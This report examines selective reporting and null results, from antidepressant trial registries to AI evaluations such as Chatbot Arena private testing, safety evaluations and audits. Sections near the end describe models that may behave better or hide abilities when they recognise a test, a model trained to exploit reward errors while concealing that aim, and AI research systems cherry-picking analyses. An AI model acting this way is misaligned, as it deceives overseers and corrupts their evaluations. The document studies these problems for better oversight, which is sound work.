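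Both measurements were possible because someone other than the researchers had listed the studies before the results came in. The lists were nearly complete because researchers needed drug approval or survey funding from the organizations that kept them. But a list of studies doesn't necessarily include their results. The FDA had the results, whereas Franco and colleagues had to email the researchers behind more than 100 experiments, and dropped 21 for which they couldn't establish either the result or whether it had been published. Neither list covers everything. All of Turner's trials tested drugs that won approval, so they provide no evidence about drugs that companies abandoned.

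### Registration and the duty to post results

A trial registry is a public list where researchers enter each trial and its planned outcomes before it starts, so that anyone can later see which results are missing. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that registration in advance would be a condition of publication. In 2005 the registration rate rose by 73% within five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), an update of a 2008 study.

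The editors' rule was close to a reliance condition, because researchers could still run an unregistered trial but could no longer expect a leading journal to publish it. The 73% rise is only a before-and-after comparison, though a rise that sharp is unlikely to be a coincidence. Many journals that claim to follow the rule have continued to publish trials registered late or not at all.

A 2007 US law added a duty to post clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) reports that results are due within one year of a trial's primary completion and that the maximum fine is $10,000 a day. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The agency recently found that 29.6% of the trials it examined had no results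 on the site, as BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports. These were trials it considered "highly likely" to fall under the law. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not give the period it had examined, so the figure can't show whether compliance is getting better or worse.

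The FDA said the gap makes successes look more common than they are. This is likely, given what happened with antidepressants, but the 29.6% doesn't prove it, because the public can't see the missing results. The registry shows how many trials are missing, which limits how wrong a reader can be. Suppose researchers register 100 trials and post results for 70, of which 50 are positive. The apparent success rate is 71%, but the true rate is between 50%, if all the missing trials failed, and 80%, if they all succeeded. Rosenthal couldn't set such limits because he didn't know how many studies were missing.

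The FDA has seldom used its powers. It begins with a preliminary notice, which can lead to a formal notice and then a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. At about 18 preliminary notices a year, covering the 3,000 trials would take roughly 170 years. According to the FDA's reply (2024), a campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned for at least 250 a year and for fines on those who ignored a formal notice. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion. By the 2022 update, more than $5 billion in uncollected fines had built up under the law.

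About 70% of trials therefore comply with a duty that the regulator hardly enforces. Without a comparable figure from before the law, we can't say how much of that compliance the law produced.

### Did reporting improve?

The antidepressant update compares trials of older drugs with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged half of the 30 newer trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The update counts four such trials out of 37 for the older drugs, while the original paper counted three out of 36.) The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

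Six of the newer trials remained unpublished, and the update gives no registry number for any of them. All 22 trials with a number were published in some form, although two negative ones appeared only in a joint paper that highlighted a positive result. Its authors had obtained that result by changing how they handled patients who dropped out. Registration may not be the reason for the difference, because two trials without a number were also published, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single decision may explain most of the gap. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the new policies played a major role, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to much of the improvement anyway.

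Results changed more in large American heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

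Registration could explain this. All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance, but none of the earlier ones had, so the earlier researchers could measure several things and present whichever came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

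However, every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at about the same time. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't establish a cause.

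The kind of outcome also changed, but that doesn't explain the fall. Roughly half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, which are harder to prevent. Yet even among the trials that counted such events, about seven of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, against one of the 21 later ones. Five of the earlier trials reduced deaths from any cause, compared with at most one of the later ones. Registration doesn't easily explain that difference, because researchers have little room to choose among definitions of death. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it may also mean that the later treatments were less effective. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the size of that part is unknown.

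### Outcomes switched after registration

Researchers don't always report the outcomes they register. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the pre-trial plan and counted any disclosed change as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies. The articles left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

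The 87% includes trials that omitted one minor measure out of a dozen. Thirteen trials (19%) had a more serious failure: they left out a primary outcome, the result the trial was mainly designed to measure. *COMPare* didn't examine whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier review that it cites found discrepancies in primary outcomes in a median of 31% of trials. Among the trials where researchers had checked which results the switching favoured, it favoured significant ones in half.

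The trials in *COMPare* had planned an average of 1.4 primary and 12.2 secondary outcomes. If a treatment has no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 13.6 outcomes is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^13.6, or about 50%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the chance, and some of the significant results would suggest harm. But a researcher who can choose which outcome to report after seeing the results will often find one that makes a useless treatment look effective.

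Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the letters cited. Nobody could have found the discrepancies without the dated plans in the registry. But each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and editors often declined to require corrections.

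### Accepting a study before its results exist

For a Registered Report, reviewers assess a study's question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. This removes the reason to hide a null result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

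The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. A study with 80% power, a common target, has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If psychologists tested only true hypotheses with 80% power and published everything, 80% of their papers would be positive. To reach 96% honestly, they would need to be right nearly every time and run much larger studies than most do. The 44% is what we'd expect if about half of the hypotheses were true, given 80% power and a 5% rate of false positives. It is also close to the figures from complete lists of studies. The FDA judged about half of the antidepressant trials positive, and 41% of the TESS experiments strongly supported their hypotheses.

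But psychologists chose which format to use. Those who choose a Registered Report may be more careful, or may use it for hypotheses they already doubt. Many use it to repeat earlier studies, although the preprint of *An excess of positive results* reports that leaving out direct replications raised the share of positive results only to 50%. The preprint also notes that the study did not directly test whether the format reduces bias. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a thesis that matched Registered Reports more closely with similar ordinary papers, says there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended. Still, the comparison shows that journals that commit in advance to publishing a study will publish many null results, so editors can find studies worth accepting without knowing the results.

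Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) surveyed 11,069 researchers for the scientific publisher Springer Nature. In *The benefits of sharing null results*, a chapter of their report, 85% of respondents call sharing null results important, and 13% say they have cancelled a planned study because someone else's null result made it unnecessary. But only 2,119 respondents, or 19%, had ever submitted a paper based mainly on null results. Some of the others had none to submit. An AI system that plans experiments from published papers can't benefit from null results that were never published, as Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking*.

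Another chapter, *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, reports that 82% of respondents think journals are less likely to accept papers with null results. Of those who had submitted one, 58% said a journal had accepted their latest submission, which is close to the share of written-up null results that reached print in Franco's study. The 58% figure doesn't disprove the majority view, because researchers probably submit only their most publishable null results, and the survey has no acceptance rate for positive results to compare with. One American physicist had a null result rejected three times before publishing it, while a positive result typically needed a single submission. The respondents chose to take part, so they may care about null results more than most scientists do.

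### Which lessons apply to AI

The best-supported lesson is to check reported results against a list that the person reporting them doesn't control. A developer that tests its own AI model often has the only record of the tests, so outsiders, like Rosenthal, can't count the results that went unreported. The FDA and TESS had good lists because drug companies needed FDA approval and social scientists wanted TESS to run their survey experiments. A hospital that pays for an AI system to read its scans, or a court that supervises a document search, could likewise insist on a list of the planned runs before the work starts.

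Registering the plan also makes sense for AI. A developer that states in advance which tests it will run, how many attempts it will allow and what will count as success can't drop failures or change the measure without contradicting its plan. The *COMPare* audit suggests that many will do so anyway unless somebody compares the plan with the report. That comparison should take less work for software than for medicine, since a program can check a log against a plan if both follow a standard format.

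Simple conditions have a better enforcement record than large penalties. The FDA can fine offenders only by pursuing each one separately, which it rarely does. A journal editor only has to refuse a paper, and registrations jumped soon after editors said they would refuse papers on unregistered trials. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for a reliance condition, but the editors' rule gave researchers a reason only to register their trials, not to publish the ones that failed. A reliance condition for AI would similarly give someone who found nothing no reason to record what the system missed, unless people want to rely on the null result itself, as when a company cites a clean safety test.

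A one-year deadline for reporting results is tolerable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades. But AI models change within weeks, and a test result posted a year later would describe a system that few people still use. The record of what a system missed therefore has to be reported together with what it found. Null results also lose value faster, because a model's failure to find a flaw may mean little once its successor is available, whereas a sound trial in which a drug failed is still useful ten years later.

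AI runs are also far cheaper and more numerous than clinical trials. A drug company can't secretly run a 400-patient trial 50 times, register the version that worked and then run it once more for the public. An AI developer could do the equivalent in an afternoon, so registering the final run isn't enough, and the log has to include the earlier runs too. Attempts are also harder to define. Everyone agrees on what 74 trials are, but the thousand runs in which Mythos searched OpenBSD could count as a thousand attempts or as one. The plan has to define what counts as an attempt, because a developer could otherwise pick the definition after seeing the results and so choose its own success rate.

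AI test runs usually cost little, so someone who doubts a system's reported success rate can often repeat the test, provided the developer has kept that version of the model available. Turner and colleagues could never have repeated 74 antidepressant trials to check the published results.

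## Unreported runs and null results in AI evaluations

An AI developer can test dozens of versions of a model and publish only the best score, which makes the model look better than it is. A complete list of the runs would expose this, but it would not show whether a safety test that found nothing was too weak to find anything.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. If one model leads another by 100 points, visitors should prefer its answers about 64% of the time.

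Developers can also enter unreleased models under false names and learn how each one scores, but the public sees a score only if the developer releases the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often this happens. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they also collected 5,800 live contests from January to March 2025, including the models' statements about their own identity.

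"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 privately tested model versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. Reka, a small company, had one, and university laboratories had none. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers saw only a sample of the contests and did not check every specialised leaderboard.

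Even if all 27 of Meta's versions were equally good, their scores would differ, because each score depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will be about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. The best of ten will be about 1.5 above, and the best of 50 about 2.25, so most of the advantage comes from the first few versions.

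The gain from reporting only the best of several equally good models depends on the number of votes each receives. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Each percentage point equals about seven leaderboard points, so the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good models would gain about 22 points by chance. After 3,000 votes, the gain falls to about 13.

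Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard. They entered the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer could still have published the higher score. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

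The larger gap could be partly real, since the two versions did well on different tests. This makes the total gain from private testing hard to estimate. Singh and colleagues simulated it by drawing versions at random around an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their main text. The first figure implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. The simulated gain therefore depends mostly on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard's operator can say how much Meta gained.

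The study also found that private testing gives developers data, because each version they enter collects more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) shared about 30%. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A developer could therefore climb the leaderboard by learning what its visitors like, without making a better model overall.

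The leaderboard's operator officially listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but the researchers counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing without telling their developers. Dropping models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the scoring method compares two models through the opponents they have in common.

### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It correctly points out that the simulated 100 points came from a spread the researchers had chosen. LMArena estimates that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Applying the rough arithmetic above to this case gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is believable. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests, which matters only where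 models are nearly tied, as they often are at the top of the leaderboard.

LMArena also denies that the policy was secret or unfair. It says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as LMArena's system could handle. Singh and several of the other researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. According to LMArena, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

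LMArena argues that the purpose of a good test is to find the better version, if there is one. This is mostly right for someone choosing a model to use. If a company tries 27 versions and releases the best, the customer gets that version and has little reason to care about the other 26. But the published score has to be for the model the customer gets. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and differed from the model people could download. The unreported scores also matter to anyone using the leaderboard to compare developers, because a weaker developer with 27 entries can overtake a stronger one with a single entry.

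Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap private testing at, for example, three versions at a time. LMArena agreed to neither in its reply. It planned to state openly that developers may test several versions, and to mark retired models. It also planned to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

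The label only partly solves the problem. If a model has 2,000 votes from private testing and then receives 2,000 more, averaging them only halves the effect of luck. LMArena could remove that effect by leaving the earlier votes out of the published score, just as a drug company that picks the best of several doses must test it again on new patients. The threshold is also generous, because a developer that tests exactly ten versions avoids the label but still gains about three-quarters as much from luck as one that tests 27.

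LMArena, unlike outsiders, knows who entered every private model and how each one scored, much as the Food and Drug Administration knew about the unpublished antidepressant trials. With almost no work, LMArena could publish the number of versions tested next to each score. Readers could then allow for luck without seeing the private models' scores.

### When an AI tries many analyses

An AI system that does research can make the same kind of selection without anyone noticing. Suppose a scientist asks it whether a gene affects a disease. The system can leave out different patients, adjust for different factors and try several statistical tests, then report only the combination that gave the clearest answer. It can do this in minutes, while a human researcher might take weeks.

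Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain in *Phantom Evidence* how unreported analyses weaken a finding. The strength of the evidence is the chance of seeing a convincing result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing one if it is false. Polishing a result makes it look more convincing in both cases, so it adds no evidence. Trying more analyses mainly raises the chance of a convincing result when the claim is false, which lowers the ratio.

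In one illustration, a true effect gives a convincing result 90% of the time, and a false one does so 2% of the time. A convincing result from a single analysis is therefore 45 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is false. If the system instead tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance that at least one is convincing when the effect is false is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A convincing reported result is then only about three times as likely if the effect is real. A scientist who initially gave the claim a 10% chance should raise this to 83% after the single analysis, but only to about 25% after the best of 20.

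These figures are invented, and Kamitani and Shirakawa do not measure how often AI systems make such mistakes. They also warn that the number of effectively independent analyses is what matters. A system that makes 500 small changes to one calculation may have had no more chances to be wrong than one that tried 20 quite different calculations. A log with 500 entries therefore shows that selection took place, but not how much it weakened the result.

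One recommended way to measure how often an AI system reports a convincing result by chance is a negative control, which means running the whole procedure on data where the effect can't exist. A scientist looking for a gene that predicts a disease could shuffle the patients' diagnoses, so that no gene can predict them except by chance, and give the shuffled data to the system with the same instructions. If the system reports a convincing gene in 33 of 100 shuffled datasets, its one convincing result from the real data is weak evidence. The control must include the step where the system selects what to report. It also assumes that the system works the same way on shuffled data, which may not be true if it detects that the diagnoses make no sense.

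A negative control can therefore partly substitute for a record of failed analyses, and it works even when that record is incomplete. But it measures only false findings. To learn how often the system overlooks a real gene, the scientist would have to plant one and check whether the system finds it.

### Failed attempts in mathematics

Failed attempts don't affect whether a computer-checked proof is correct, but mathematicians need to know about them to judge what a model can do. In 2026, mathematicians began asking about them.

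*OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, August 2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, reported a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to obtain ten solutions it had announced, which would be a success rate of 2%. The blogger did not know how reliable the source was and admitted to possible confirmation bias, but thought the figure was in the expected range.

The following month, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, AGMAI, whose nine members are unpaid. The group asked other mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies.

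AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. It asks any company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and say how many similarly difficult problems its models tried and failed to solve. For each result, it asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

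OpenAI released its 372 results a week later. It said it had drawn on the group's advice and was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, which was about 4,000. The group has no power over OpenAI, so this is an encouraging sign that a company will disclose its failures when respected people ask. But OpenAI followed the advice only in part. It supplied reasoning summaries for just ten results and gave the computing effort as an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

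Even the success rate depends on what counts as a solution. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. If only full solutions count, the model solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6% instead of 9%. The average time may also mislead. OpenAI said that one of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more than three hours.

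OpenAI's success rate has been given as 2%, 45%, 9% or 6%, depending on the announcement or rumour and the definition used. All four figures could be correct, because the models and the problems differed. AGMAI therefore asks how the company chose the problems as well as how many it tried. The group doesn't ask for a list of the failed problems, which would probably be more useful than a percentage to a mathematician about to work on one of them.

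Someone outside the company can avoid much of this selective reporting by choosing the problems. First Proof, for example, sets small batches of research-level questions and grades the answers. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of the ten questions in the second batch right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Its three or four failures are public too. However, the batches are so small that a score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 35% to 93%.

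A fixed list also doesn't define what counts as one attempt. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's account of its work on First Proof problems, in which staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. First Proof's rules forbid human mathematical input. Someone who tells a model which of its failed attempts to pursue is using those failures to reach the success, so the final answer is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

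### When a clean safety test is informative

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none. A null result is informative only if the test would probably have found the ability had it been there.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If a test detects this ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. If the test detects it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26%. A company with a clean result from either test could truthfully report that it found no dangerous capability.

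A test may miss an ability if evaluators do too little *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. A model may fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it has time to reason, a search tool and several attempts. Someone who wants to misuse the model can give it all of these, so a test that leaves them out will underestimate the danger.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between January 2022 and April 2026. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released about nine months apart. Only 21% of papers on models that can reason before answering stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

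Small weaknesses in a test can compound. If nine choices each reduce a model's measured performance by 5%, the test will show only 63% of the model's ability, and if each reduces it by 10%, the test will show 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor give this calculation as an illustration and note that real choices interact. Their study shows that when a paper reports that AI can't do something, readers often lack the information to judge whether a better test would have given a different answer. It doesn't show that particular papers were wrong, because they did not repeat any of the tests on better models. Most of these papers were not safety tests, and a company's own evaluators can at least use its newest model.

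The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack once in every 1,000 requests. An evaluator who makes 100 requests has a 90% chance of getting none. That result shows only that the rate is probably below 3%, by the 3/n rule for samples with no hits. If the public makes a million such requests, the model will give usable instructions about 1,000 times. The AAIMES Network therefore advises evaluators to say whether a test represents a single request or a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways.

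### Testing with and without safeguards

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the rest. If a test of the finished product finds nothing dangerous, the model may lack the dangerous knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and the safeguards worked. The difference matters because people find ways around safeguards, and anyone who obtains a copy of the model may be able to remove them.

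*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four models that are now old. The researchers measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
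|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused at similar rates, but o1 knew far more, so its safety depended more on its safeguards. A test of refusals alone would have missed this difference. A test of knowledge alone would have missed that GPT-4o complied much more often than o1, since the two knew about the same amount. The chemistry questions are only a rough stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, and the researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards.

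A July 2025 comparison of what companies had published found that only OpenAI had reported tests both with safeguards in place and on versions that seldom refuse, and only for o1. Anthropic had reported tests of versions that seldom refuse, while Google had reported only tests with safeguards in place. Meta had said that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" for Llama 3.1, but had given few details. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the reports are not evidence of what companies do now.

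Meta's sentence shows why a null result needs a record of the test. It could summarise weeks of attempts by experts to get help from the model, or a single afternoon's work. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 and retrain it, so the most important test was one without safeguards, but it is unclear from the sentence whether Meta tested the model with or without them.

### Models that recognise a test

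A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise, or hide an ability. Running more attempts doesn't solve this problem, because the model may recognise all of them as tests.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests of whether a model will deceive its user and sees no deception. If the model treats every test as real, the 3/n rule puts the rate of deception below 0.3%. But if it recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 50 tests are informative, and the evaluator doesn't know which. The rate could then be as high as 6%.

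Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. That year, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a clean result would hold in ordinary use, although the experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

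Evaluators can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognises a test. If the model misbehaves in 4% of the runs where it doesn't mention a test and in none of the runs where it does, a report with only the overall rate would give a misleadingly low figure. The check isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

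Researchers can test how often audits catch a hidden problem by training a model to have one and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The share of audits that find it is an estimate of the auditors' recall.

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that this was its aim. Four teams then investigated the model. Three could inspect its internal workings and training data, and they found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

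Three of the four teams succeeded, an estimated recall of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% range is about 19% to 99%. The experiment is more useful for showing that access matters, although one failure is not much evidence of that either. Outside auditors often have only the kind of access that the unsuccessful team had, so a clean audit from them may mean much less than one from inside the company.

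AI systems can repeat such an audit many times, which gives a better estimate of how often it succeeds. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden aim in 13% of its runs under realistic conditions. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. A clean result from one run of the first agent would lower the expert's estimated chance of a serious problem from 30% to about 27%, while a clean result from the combined system would lower it to about 20%. These agents used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may well do better, but their success rate has to be measured before a clean audit can count for more.

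One planted flaw may not represent others. AuditBench, released in early 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including excessive flattery and secret loyalty to a country. Auditing agents did better on models trained on documents describing the behaviour than on models trained on examples of it. An auditor's recall therefore depends partly on how the flaw was planted, and a flaw that arises by accident during training may be harder to find than either kind of planted flaw.

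A company that reports a clean audit could also run the same audit on a few models with planted flaws and report how many of the flaws it caught. "We found nothing, and the same method found 12 of 20 planted flaws" is a much better safety claim than "we found nothing", even though the method missed 40% of the planted flaws.

### What reporting templates ask for

Several groups have designed standard forms for reporting AI evaluations. Most of these forms focus on the published result, so that others can understand or repeat it, and include few questions about unpublished runs.

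In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe the most ambitious of these reporting efforts. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a website that gathers public results into one format. Their wider framework covers advance plans, trial runs, logs and whether a model might be aware that it is being tested. But the website mainly includes what is likely to appear in published reports. It leaves trial runs and advance commitments to other systems, such as registries, though it has a field for a link to an advance plan.

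The website covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical test had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. For 180 combinations of model and test that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. The field for an advance plan was always empty.

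These figures are the best evidence on what evaluators disclose, but they don't show that developers refused to fill in a form. The website collects information automatically from existing sources and may miss settings that a developer published in a long report. It also omits any score that a company kept to itself, so the database could be missing most of the failures even if every entry were complete.

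In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a one-page summary of the languages, abilities and safety tests on which a developer has evaluated a model, with a space for outside risk assessments. They filled it in themselves for three models. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, every entry for safety tests and outside assessments reads "N.A". A reader can't tell whether nobody ran a safety test or somebody ran one and didn't publish it. If the template had separate boxes for "not tested" and "tested but not reported", a developer would have to say which.

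Governments' advice is no more demanding. The AAIMES Network's disclosure guidance, described in the first section, recommends "selective disclosure", which means withholding details that could help an attacker or spoil a test. That is reasonable, but an evaluator can withhold a dangerous prompt and still disclose how many prompts it tried. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives more technical advice on automated tests. It does not cover interpreting results or attempts to break a model's safeguards, the areas where a null result most needs explaining. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft standard in 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

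The strictest proposal, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), covers studies that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of the others. It recommends that researchers register their plans, but warns that this gives weak protection against selective reporting unless they also disclose the outcomes. At its lowest level of transparency, researchers only have to say whether they followed each practice. At a higher level, an independent party confirms that they registered a complete plan before collecting any data.

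The guidelines also ask researchers to lower the significance threshold for announcing a new effect from the usual 5% to 0.5%. If a researcher tries 27 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one passes falls from 75% to about 13%. The stricter threshold therefore offers some protection even when nobody discloses the failed analyses, though it also makes real effects easier to miss. Nobody has yet tried the guidelines as a whole or tested whether they improve research.

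These templates could all cover unreported runs with little extra work. A developer could state how many versions of the model it tested, how many runs it started and how many of those runs it is reporting. For Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, the number of versions tested would have been at least 27.

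## What AI and records laws now require

The reporting templates described above are voluntary, but several laws now apply to AI developers and to organisations that use AI. For each law, we need to know whether anyone must record misses and null results, how long they must keep the record, who can see it, and what happens if there is no record. Most of these laws require reports of serious harm and summaries of test results, but have no rule about ordinary misses or abandoned runs. The main exceptions are in EU law, and some of those do not apply yet.

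### Rules for developers

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

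A company whose tests found nothing dangerous has to publish that result, at least in summary. It doesn't have to state how many tests it ran, how many crashed or how likely the tests were to detect a danger. The law requires it to keep information for five years only if it redacted that information from a published document, so it could delete the results of a test that the document never mentioned.

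The rules on incidents are stricter. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. These incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

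California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and two provisions of the law could apply to some selective reporting. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would probably break this rule if it ran 20 tests, saw a danger in one and announced that it had found none. The rule probably wouldn't cover a company that lost half its runs to crashes and truthfully said that the rest showed no danger. The other provision penalises large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to log every run would be legally bound to do so, but the law doesn't require that promise.

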